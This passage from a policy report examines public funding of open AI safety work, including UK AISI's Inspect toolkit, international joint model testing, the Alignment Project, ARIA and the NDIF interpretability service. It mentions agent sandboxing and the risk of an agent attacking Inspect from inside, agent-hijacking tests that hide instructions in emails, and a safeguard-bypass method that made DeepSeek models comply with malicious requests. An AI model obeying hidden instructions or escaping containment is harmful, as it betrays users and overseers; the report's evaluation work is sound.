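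The strategy does not give the instrument its own budget. It estimates that all its open-source measures, including business accelerators and training, will need €2 billion over seven years from public and private sources. *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu, 2026) welcomes the instrument but argues that this total leaves too little for maintenance. The OSI, which maintains the standard definition of open source, is more hopeful and thinks the instrument and the proposed European Competitiveness Fund could together do the job of a European Sovereign Tech Fund. Much depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments were still negotiating when the strategy appeared.

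In November the Commission proposed a much bigger fund with a similar name, the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* that it would put €50 billion into shares in European technology companies to keep them based in Europe. That is 25 times the estimate for all the open-source measures, and it would buy assets that Europe could own. In *Kein Moos für Open Source*, Menhard (2026) reports that experts said the German government's draft budget for 2027 fell well short of its promises on open source.

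## Britain's open software for testing AI models

Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) wrote its own open software, whereas Germany pays people to maintain open code that others wrote. On 10 May 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for evaluating AI models. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), no state-backed body had previously released an AI safety testing platform for wider use. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but Inspect is still open.

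### How Inspect runs an evaluation

The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* uses the Sally-Anne test as an example. The test measures how well someone can work out what other people believe, including when those beliefs are wrong.

The evaluation starts with a dataset, which is a table with a question and its correct answer in each row. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question asks where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the correct answer is the pantry.

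A solver then sends the question to the model. In this example, it prompts the model to reason step by step, collects the answer, and prompts the model to criticise and revise it. A scorer then compares the final answer with the correct one. Because the model may reply in several sentences, the example uses a language model to mark the reply instead of searching it for the word "pantry". Inspect saves the results in a log, by default on the user's own computer. The user can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting.

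Testing an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task, is more complicated. In a typical hacking challenge, the agent has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Its commands could damage real systems, so Inspect runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment:

1. The solver gives the model its goal and a set of tools, such as a command line or a web browser.
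2. The model asks to run a command. Inspect, which sits outside the sandbox, sends the command in and returns the output to the model.
3. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, for example on how much text it may produce.
4. The scorer checks whether the model found the flag. The log shows each step, so testers can see why it succeeded or failed.

In August 2025 UK AISI released extra software for isolating models during tests, described in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Testers can use lightweight containers for simple tasks and separate virtual machines for high-risk ones. They choose which tools the model gets, how strictly to isolate it from the host computer, and whether it can reach the internet. The institute acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect itself from inside the sandbox.

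### The licence and the users

Britain released Inspect under the MIT License. It's FOSS, a website about open-source software, explains that this licence lets anyone copy, modify, merge, publish and distribute the code. Users may also sell it, and the main condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. A foreign government could therefore adapt Inspect in secret, and a company could sell a closed-source version. Neither would have to ask Britain's permission, pay for the code or share improvements.

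Later in 2024 the institute worked with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and Canada's Vector Institute to launch Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by then, including some from leading AI companies and other countries' safety institutes. Allaire also founded Meridian Labs, which helps develop Inspect. By June 2026 Inspect had over 240 contributors and the collection had over 200 evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

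These figures come from the institute and count contributors, not users. The institute's named examples are better evidence that Inspect is useful. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months, then gave up its own framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, an American evaluation group, built its testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. The institute also helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the sandboxing software. It is less clear how much the AI companies use Inspect in their own testing, since an engineer can contribute to a tool without the whole company adopting it.

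Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), a European Commission article, suggested that open tools like Inspect could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. If so, British taxpayers would help implement a law that Britain had no part in making.

### Use in China

At least one Chinese state-backed laboratory has used Inspect. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses 18 American, Chinese and European models for dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes the laboratory as government-backed and lists it among China's closest equivalents to a safety institute.

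The laboratory used Inspect to measure the general abilities of AI agents and compared the results with its findings on risk. One of the two tests, GAIA, has 165 questions that require skills such as searching the web and handling files. Inspect ran each question in its own container, and each model had five attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 61.2 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1, the best Chinese model, solved 50.3 per cent.

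Inspect, the British software, helped a Chinese state laboratory measure how far Chinese models were behind American ones, which is useful to competitors as well as safety researchers. But the laboratory would have managed without Inspect, since it ran most of its general tests on OpenCompass, a Chinese open-source framework, and the GAIA benchmark is public. The laboratory also calls AI safety "a global public good" and published its findings, so Britain received some of the benefit.

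There is no similar evidence that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba use Inspect in their own work. They may do so without anyone knowing, because the licence does not require users to identify themselves.

### Joint tests with other countries

An international network of AI institutes, founded in November 2024, also uses Inspect. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

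The network has published three joint tests:

| Date | Subject | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mathematics, reading and knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom |

The first was a trial run with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. The testers used both Inspect and Moonshot, an open tool from Singapore, partly to learn how to make the two work together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on the same school mathematics questions, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in America's. The three teams shared their code and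 logs and found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

A government that relied on the first Singaporean result would have thought the model was noticeably weaker than it was. Shared software can prevent this kind of error, but testers who use it may still give the model different instructions. On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 with Britain's basic prompt and 82.7 with a more elaborate American one. Both prompts were reasonable, so the testers also had to report exactly what they did.

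UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest exercise, which included about 1,500 tasks on data leaks and fraud in nine languages. Testers used two AI models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, and the models' verdicts differed from those of human markers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. In the cybersecurity tests, agents ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. More capable agents could probably have worked around these faults, but the faults may still have made the models look less dangerous than they were.

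The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although it remains a member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint test and traced what each member did in the three exercises. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and marked answers in Kiswahili, but the paper found no record of it running a model. It found no record of Canada running one either, so national income cannot fully explain which members ran models.

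Kenya could have downloaded Inspect for free, but the software does not come with computing power, and Adan and colleagues found no public evidence that Kenya's institute had dedicated computing power. They could not tell whether Kenya and Canada had chosen their roles.

Since then, the network has concentrated on written guidance. It completed its first best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026, and anyone can read it. The network therefore produces some public goods, but only members can join the tests and discussions behind them.

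### The Engineering Playbook and the closed tests

On 18 June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around Inspect. It has five parts:

- **Evaluate** covers the tests themselves.
- **Isolate** explains how to contain them.
- **Connect** deals with access to companies' models, including cost control and records of who used what.
- **Run** describes the researchers' working environment, such as their computers and data.
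- **Scale** is about running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

The institute suggests that other organisations could use the Playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI". The Playbook records some of the know-how that a new institute would otherwise have to acquire by trial and error or by hiring people from an older one. But the institute shares its methods and infrastructure only "where we can", and some parts have no public code.

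UK AISI is more guarded about the content of its tests. Inspect Evals consists largely of benchmarks that were already public. The institute also has its own chemistry, biology and hacking tests, and for the sensitive ones it generally publishes headline results without the questions. For example, it reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. As early as February 2024, the trade association techUK (2024) mentioned restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

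Canada's institute argued in 2026 for as much openness as possible, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But it would withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with methods for getting around a model's safeguards, because publishing them could spoil the tests and help people misuse AI.

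Britain can release the Inspect framework and keep sensitive datasets secret because the framework works the same way with any dataset. Publishing a dataset on nerve agents, for example, could teach people how to make them, because it includes the correct answers. Another country can also use Inspect with its own secret questions, without showing Britain the questions or the results. This makes Inspect more attractive to a rival, but it also means that Britain may not learn what the rival discovers.

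The boundary is less clear for hacking. Inspect Evals includes Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Software that helps an agent do its best in a test may also help it in a real attack. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the network said its members had not settled what evaluators should share.

### Why Britain gave Inspect away

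The institute needed Inspect for its own work, so it would have spent most of the money even if it had kept the code private. Publishing the code added the cost of writing documentation, helping users and checking other people's contributions.

Some of the reasons for accepting that cost are well documented. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024), by an organisation that promotes open technology, says the institute wanted to build trust and encourage people to take part. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped that others would adapt Inspect and build on it, and they clearly have. As with Log4j, users have a selfish reason to contribute, because keeping a private version up to date is a burden. Some free-riders therefore end up contributing work, which increases B, the benefit at home.

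Hogarth also wanted institutes and researchers to share an approach to testing. Allaire complained that organisations were writing the same tests separately, without common standards or review by others. The conflicting mathematics scores of November 2024 show that the problem was real.

The government also said in its announcement that better testing around the world would lead to "more secure models". This is the benefit from safer systems abroad (S), though the announcement did not mention China or any other rival.

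The evidence on influence over standards is more mixed. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that releasing Inspect "cements our position as the world leader" in AI safety. Britain clearly wanted prestige, but the idea that it expected other countries' standards to follow its software's design is an inference. Any such influence is limited because Singapore and China have their own testing tools, Moonshot and OpenCompass, and anyone who dislikes a British decision can change the code.

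Inspect may also have helped UK AISI recruit engineers, who often like to work on software that their peers can see and use. The institute's *Our fourth progress report* announced Inspect in May 2024 alongside a new San Francisco office meant to "tap global talent", but the institute did not link Inspect to recruitment.

Sharing was also easier for Britain because it is not competing with China for first place in AI. Its k, the weight it puts on a rival's gain, is therefore probably lower than America's. Britain comes close to the "safety entrepreneur" that Blomquist and colleagues described, but as a close American ally it is not neutral. Shanghai AI Lab disclosed its use of Inspect in July 2025. The institute released its sandboxing software the following month and the Playbook less than a year later, so any concern about Chinese use did not stop these releases.

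## The Alignment Project and its public and private funders

Besides writing software such as Inspect, the AI Security Institute pays outside researchers. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research worldwide, with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. Companies, charities and other governments contributed, so British taxpayers paid for only part of it.

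### Who put in the money

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists two other British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), among the backers at the launch. The second wave of backers added £12 million, nearly half of it from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

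| Type of funder | Members | Amounts announced |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AI Security Institute, UKRI, ARIA | None |
| Other governments | Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS |
| Charities, research bodies and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and others | None |

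These figures set only an upper limit on the public share. OpenAI's grant is about 21 per cent of the £27 million, so governments provided at most about 79 per cent. If the total includes £5 million of AWS credits at face value, the limit falls to about 61 per cent. The true share is probably lower, since Microsoft, Anthropic and the charities gave undisclosed amounts.

Unlike CERN, the Alignment Project has no formula for contributions. A government that pays nothing can still read whatever grant winners publish, and its universities can apply for grants. The United States government is not a backer, but researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford won money in the first round.

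Each of the fund's backers may score applications by its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection but paid for more of the projects that experts had already reviewed.

That still leaves a possible conflict of interest, because the institute tests the models of companies that help pay for its grants. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand access to those models. It therefore already had a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and their donations give it another.

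### The first round

Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million.

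Each shortlisted team spent several weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, an expert who did not sit on the judging panel. The 41 shortlisted teams that did not win funding still received some expert advice, which is one way to spread tacit knowledge.

The institute described three projects to illustrate the range:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how trustworthy it is.
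- **Rules and incentives.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying mechanism design, the economics of writing rules that lead self-interested parties to behave well. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying what a system should remember, because developers can make an AI system forget things on purpose.
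- **Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

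The competitive gain to a rival (G in the funding test) would vary widely among these projects. Better rules for AI systems already in use would do little to make a rival's models more powerful. The Stanford team will test whether a change to the design of language models speeds up training and improves performance, which any developer would want. Scientist AI probably falls between the two, since a system that judges evidence well is more useful as well as safer.

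Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research focus. The institute promised applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, but it is awkward that one of the three projects it chose to publicise belongs to an adviser's organisation.

### Who may apply and who owns the results

Universities, non-profits and companies can apply to the Alignment Project. A university qualifies if it is eligible for grants from its country's main research funding agency. Researchers can be of any nationality and work in any country, subject to due diligence and money-laundering checks, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

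The rules do not mention China, so a Chinese university could apply, but it might fail the checks or score badly with a backer that did not want to support Chinese research. The government did not name the eight winning countries when it announced the awards. The written rules are still much more open than the Pentagon's, which exclude listed Chinese institutions by name.

Grant winners own any intellectual property they develop. The Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. Outsiders have no such right, unlike users of Inspect.

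The Alignment Project's terms do not require winners to publish. Applicants must explain how they will share their findings, and this counts towards their score, but sharing them with a few companies or regulators might be enough. Restrictions on publication vary by research project and funder. Companies may receive venture capital, and their investors may want to keep valuable results private.

Unlike the funders of the Human Genome Project, the Alignment Project relies on academics' habit of publishing. Their careers depend on it, so they usually publish their work, and most of the results will probably appear in papers. A start-up is less likely to publish, and if it kept a good safety method secret, Britain would lose some of S, the benefit of safer systems abroad. The institute could limit this loss by using its licence to pass the method on, provided the start-up had given it enough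 detail.

### The government's reasons

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, justified the fund in July 2025 by saying that alignment research would protect the public and national security, and would help AI deliver growth and skilled jobs. The government argued in the same announcement that solving alignment would remove lack of trust as a major barrier to the use of AI and "maintain Britain's competitive edge". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in February 2026 that "we can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it".

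Britain can give the research away and still have trust and safety at home. It is harder to see how open research would give Britain a competitive edge, because American and Chinese companies can also use any new method that makes people trust AI.

Britain could still gain an edge if researchers who train on its grants later work for British companies. Its growing industry for testing and checking AI systems, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say provides 12,500 jobs, might hire some of them. But this is much less likely if the grant goes to Stanford or Yale.

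The government also called alignment "a shared international responsibility" and warned that badly aligned systems could threaten global safety. This comes close to S, but neither announcement mentioned China or argued that Britain would be safer if a rival used the research.

By 30 November 2026, safety had moved much closer to the centre of the government's case. That day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must keep control of AI. He read from a letter in which the institute warned, while acknowledging much uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). By then, however, the Alignment Project had stopped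 taking applications.

### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. In March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, however, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer more academic grants.

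The institute did not give a reason there. The money may have run out, because the first round awarded all of the £27 million. The institute's other grants are older and smaller. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund of up to £200,000 per project, which opened in March 2025, and an earlier scheme on the wider risks of AI to society, which had closed after choosing 20 projects. There was no public sign of a new call for alignment research by early December 2026.

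The government was nevertheless about to spend much more on AI. On 24 October it announced the following, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026):

| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute: testing, research and technical standards | £120 million |
| Biosecurity: a new laboratory, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million |
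| Cybersecurity: AI-powered defences and a centre for finding weaknesses | £130 million |

EconoTimes calculates in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) that these lines total £415 million. Less than a third is for the AI Security Institute, and the Treasury did not say how much of that would fund research or whether any would go to alignment grants.

The headline totals are even less useful for measuring safety research. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the Budget of 28 October included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms combined. In November, Downing Street spoke of another £500 million for cyber defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

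Cyber defence and disease surveillance protect Britain directly, whatever other countries do. If a government centre finds a weakness in a British hospital's network and the hospital fixes it, a rival gains nothing. A minister can therefore defend this spending without arguing that it is worth helping foreign laboratories. Some of the biosecurity work will benefit other countries, since a new vaccine can be useful anywhere, but that work is also easy to explain to British voters.

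The biosecurity laboratory depends even more on companies than the Alignment Project does. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million in computing and model credits, access to models and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The companies' contribution is not equivalent to £200 million in cash, because model credits cost a company less to supply than their price and the laboratory can spend them only on that company's models.

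### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research, also has its own programme, Safeguarded AI. It has £59 million, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme aims to use AI agents to help prove that important systems are safe. In the case of software that controls a power grid, for example, this would work as follows:

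1. Researchers and AI agents write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves.
2. They write a specification of what the software must never allow, such as an overloaded line.
3. They produce a proof certificate, an argument that the software meets the specification in that world model. A computer can check the certificate quickly.

The proof is only as good as the world model, so it would not protect the grid from a fault that the model left out.

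Most of the teams are in Britain, but ARIA also supports researchers at universities in Pisa and Tallinn. ARIA's account of the funded projects gives no general rule on publication. The programme has a practical reason to be open, because it is developing a common language for these models and proofs, which will be of little use unless other people adopt it. ARIA's open call for new work is for cybersecurity, which is also the priority in much of the Budget.

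### Whether private money replaces public money

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research. Resolution's founder, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive called the funding "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

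Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation, the full sum is about £119 million, over four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its awards.

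Private money on this scale might replace public money. Like Little Atlantis with defence, a government might stop funding alignment research if a foundation will pay for it and publish the results. The timing fits, because the institute dropped its plan for a second round sometime between March and August, and Resolution began work in June. But the institute had also spent its fund, and there is no direct evidence that Resolution's grant influenced the decision.

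Other evidence suggests that private money adds to public money. OpenAI's donation paid for more projects in a funding round that the institute was already running. OpenAI said it chose the fund partly because the institute had a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed, so OpenAI did not have to build its own organisation to do this work. The government also gave the institute another £120 million three months after Resolution's grant, which would be unlikely if private donors had persuaded it to withdraw.

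Some of the private money, however, might have gone to similar work even without the British fund. Schmidt Sciences, one of the charities behind the Alignment Project, had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects through its own programme. Extra money also buys less research if there are too few good researchers. Resolution promises salaries well above those at universities and most non-profits, so it may recruit some of the people the institute would like to hire or fund.

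Private donors do not seem to have reduced Britain's total spending on AI safety, but they may be changing what Britain funds. The new public money is mainly for testing, standards and security, while the largest new sum for alignment research is private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would welcome this division, as they argue that the institute should not become a research funder because it would risk overstretching its technical staff, its most valuable asset.

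Relying on donors has a weakness, because many of them owe their wealth to AI. Resolution expects large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. Research into whether AI companies' products are safe would then depend on how well those companies do. Resolution also has a narrower scope than the Alignment Project, which funded work in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. Resolution has only a small budget for grants to others, and its announcement did not promise to publish its results.

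Private donors have one advantage as funders of open research. A foundation is not competing with China for power, so it has little reason to subtract kG from a project's value. It could keep paying for research that Chinese laboratories can use even if relations between governments became much worse, unless its own government stopped it.

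## American public money for interpretability research

Interpretability researchers need a model they can look inside and enough computing power to run it. The US government funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which provides both. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs large open models on computers in Illinois, and outside researchers experiment on them over the internet. Anyone can copy NDIF's software, as with Britain's Inspect, but NDIF's computers are scarce, and the team can decide who gets an account.

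### How NDIF works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer calculates a large set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Users of a commercial chatbot see only the text that goes in and comes out, but interpretability researchers want to read and change the activations. If changing a few of them alters the answer, that is much better evidence of what they do than a correlation.

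Few universities can do this with a large model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets about 25 per cent, even though much better open models already existed. This is a problem for safety research because a finding about a weak model may not hold for a strong one.

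One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the words "The truth is the". A researcher wants to see what happens when three particular neurons, or individual units, in a middle layer become very active:

1. On a laptop, the researcher writes a few lines of code with NNsight, NDIF's free software library. The code identifies the three neurons and sets each one's value to 10.
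2. NNsight converts the code into an intervention graph, which describes the extra calculations and where they connect to the model's own.
3. The laptop sends the graph to NDIF, which has the model in memory. NDIF runs the model, substitutes the new values when it reaches those neurons, and continues through the remaining layers.
4. NDIF sends back the results that the researcher asked to save.

When the three neurons are active, the model produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". On an ordinary university supercomputer, each researcher would have to load a separate copy of the model to try this. NDIF lets many people share one copy, which saves chips and engineering work.

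NDIF works only with models whose weights its team can obtain, and the companies with the most advanced American models keep their weights secret. A company could use a similar system to let outsiders study such a model, but it would have to limit what they could save, or someone might copy the weights piece by piece.

### NDIF's money and users

The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of government awards, shows that the NSF had legally committed $6.2 million of this by August 2025. The first instalment, in May 2024, was $1.6 million, and the project runs until April 2028.

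In June 2026 NDIF's home page listed 32 graphics processors, far fewer than a commercial AI data centre has. The available models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, both more than a year old. According to the page, users of NDIF and NNsight had written over 110 papers. That is a good result for $9 million, but the count does not show how many of those researchers needed the shared computers, because some may have run NNsight on their own machines.

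In its announcement, the NSF said the purpose was to give "U.S. researchers" access to large models. NDIF's home page, however, offers free accounts without mentioning nationality and refers to users "worldwide". The team or its funder could still close accounts to particular countries, as NIH did with its genomic repositories. An account might also count as a collaboration under the NSF's planned ban on projects with restricted foreign institutions.

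Closing accounts would have little effect on a well-equipped Chinese laboratory, because it could set up its own version of the server software, which the NDIF team publishes under the same licence as Inspect. The software is a public good, while the computing time is a potential club good. Americans also benefit from foreign openness. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model that its developer gave away, and American taxpayers now pay to run it for research.

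### What the AI Action Plan recommends

The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Officials expected to carry it out within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Most of the plan concerns faster innovation, data centres and exports, but a short part calls for breakthroughs in safety research on interpretability, control and robustness. Control means keeping an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness means resistance to inputs an attacker has designed to make it fail.

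The administration made three recommendations on this research:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon, should lead a technology programme on all three subjects, working with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- The government should give the same subjects priority in its next national plan for AI research.
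- Agencies should organise a hackathon in which American academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

None of these recommendations came with funding, because only Congress can appropriate money. The plan also supports better evaluations and more computing power for researchers. Both already had backers in Congress, and the House Science Committee (2026) notes that they match recommendations from an earlier House task force on AI.

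### Calls, budgets and awards

DARPA had been funding related work for years before the plan. Its GARD programme studied how to defend AI systems against deceptive inputs, and the teams published their testing tools, including Armory, for anyone to use. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. SABER, which also predates the plan, is building a team to attack the AI in military ground vehicles and aircraft as an enemy would. The Pentagon has obvious reasons to publish general testing tools but keep secret how to fool its own drones.

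The NSF's most direct funding for AI safety also came before the plan. In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The first 11 awards totalled $10.9 million. OpenAI's donation later added private money to a public programme in Britain too.

The NSF has acted on the plan most clearly by providing computing power. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, giving researchers access to computers, data and models from agencies and companies. GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure, with a new operations centre. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it has supported more than 600 research teams. They include NDIF and a group studying how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious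 code. Other teams are identifying crop pests or planning cancer treatment, so NAIRR's whole budget should not be counted as safety funding.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration renamed it and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, far less than the £120 million in new money for Britain's institute.

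In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the institute published a tool for testing agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Researchers in Switzerland had already released a test for this, AgentDojo. The Americans adapted it to run on Britain's Inspect and added new attacks. Their strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest old one. The American institute had used Swiss and British work for free, and it put its improved version online for others to use.

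In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI. DeepSeek's engineers could also read it and learn which weaknesses to fix, so even an evaluation meant to embarrass a rival can contribute to S, the benefit from safer systems abroad.

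The rules on publication and foreign use vary with the agency:

| Programme | Must the results be published? | Limits on foreign use |
|---|---|---|
| NDIF | The NSF expects its grant holders to publish significant findings; NDIF asks other users to report their papers | None on the software; the team can refuse accounts |
| NSF safety grants | The NSF expects it, and papers must be free to read | None on published papers; from fiscal 2027, no projects with restricted institutions |
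| DARPA programmes | No; teams can usually publish fundamental research freely but need permission for other work | Bans on listed partners; export controls can cover unpublished technology |
| CAISI | No general duty; the centre chooses | None on what it publishes; it can keep sensitive tests secret |

The DARPA rule follows from the 1985 directive that protects basic research. It gives considerable discretion to the officials who write each call for proposals, because they can describe interpretability as a scientific question or as part of a weapon.

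### Reliable AI and the lead over China

The administration argues in the Action Plan that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model hard to predict and hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Better interpretability, on this argument, would let the United States use AI more fully.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made the commercial version of this argument at the White House in September 2026, saying that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Peter Kyle and Kanishka Narayan made much the same case for Britain's Alignment Project.

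NDIF shows that officials can easily justify the same research in different ways. When the NSF announced the grant, one of its officials linked the project to President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the project kept its funding, and by 2026 the NSF was presenting it as a way to advance "the next generation of AI innovation". Research with several uses is more likely to keep its funding after an election than research that depends on one party's view of the danger.

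But this reasoning is a weak defence of openness. In the funding test, reliable weapons and trusted products at home are both part of B, and the administration says little about S. If interpretability would make American AI dependable enough for the battlefield, it could do the same for Chinese AI, so a stronger military argument also means a larger G.

Suppose a project costs 10, B is 14, S is 1 and G is 6. If the government can keep the results secret and still get all of B, secrecy has a net benefit of 4. Publishing has a net benefit of 5 − 6k, so it is better only if the government puts a very low weight on China's gains, with k below one-sixth.

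But the United States would probably lose some of B through secrecy, because most American interpretability researchers could not use a secret result or correct its mistakes. Celera's restrictions reduced later work on its genes by about a quarter. If secrecy reduced B by the same share, the secret project would be worth only 0.5, and publishing would be better as long as k was below three-quarters. Genes are a poor guide to the exact loss in AI, but the example shows that an official who does not care about China's safety can still have a strong reason to publish.

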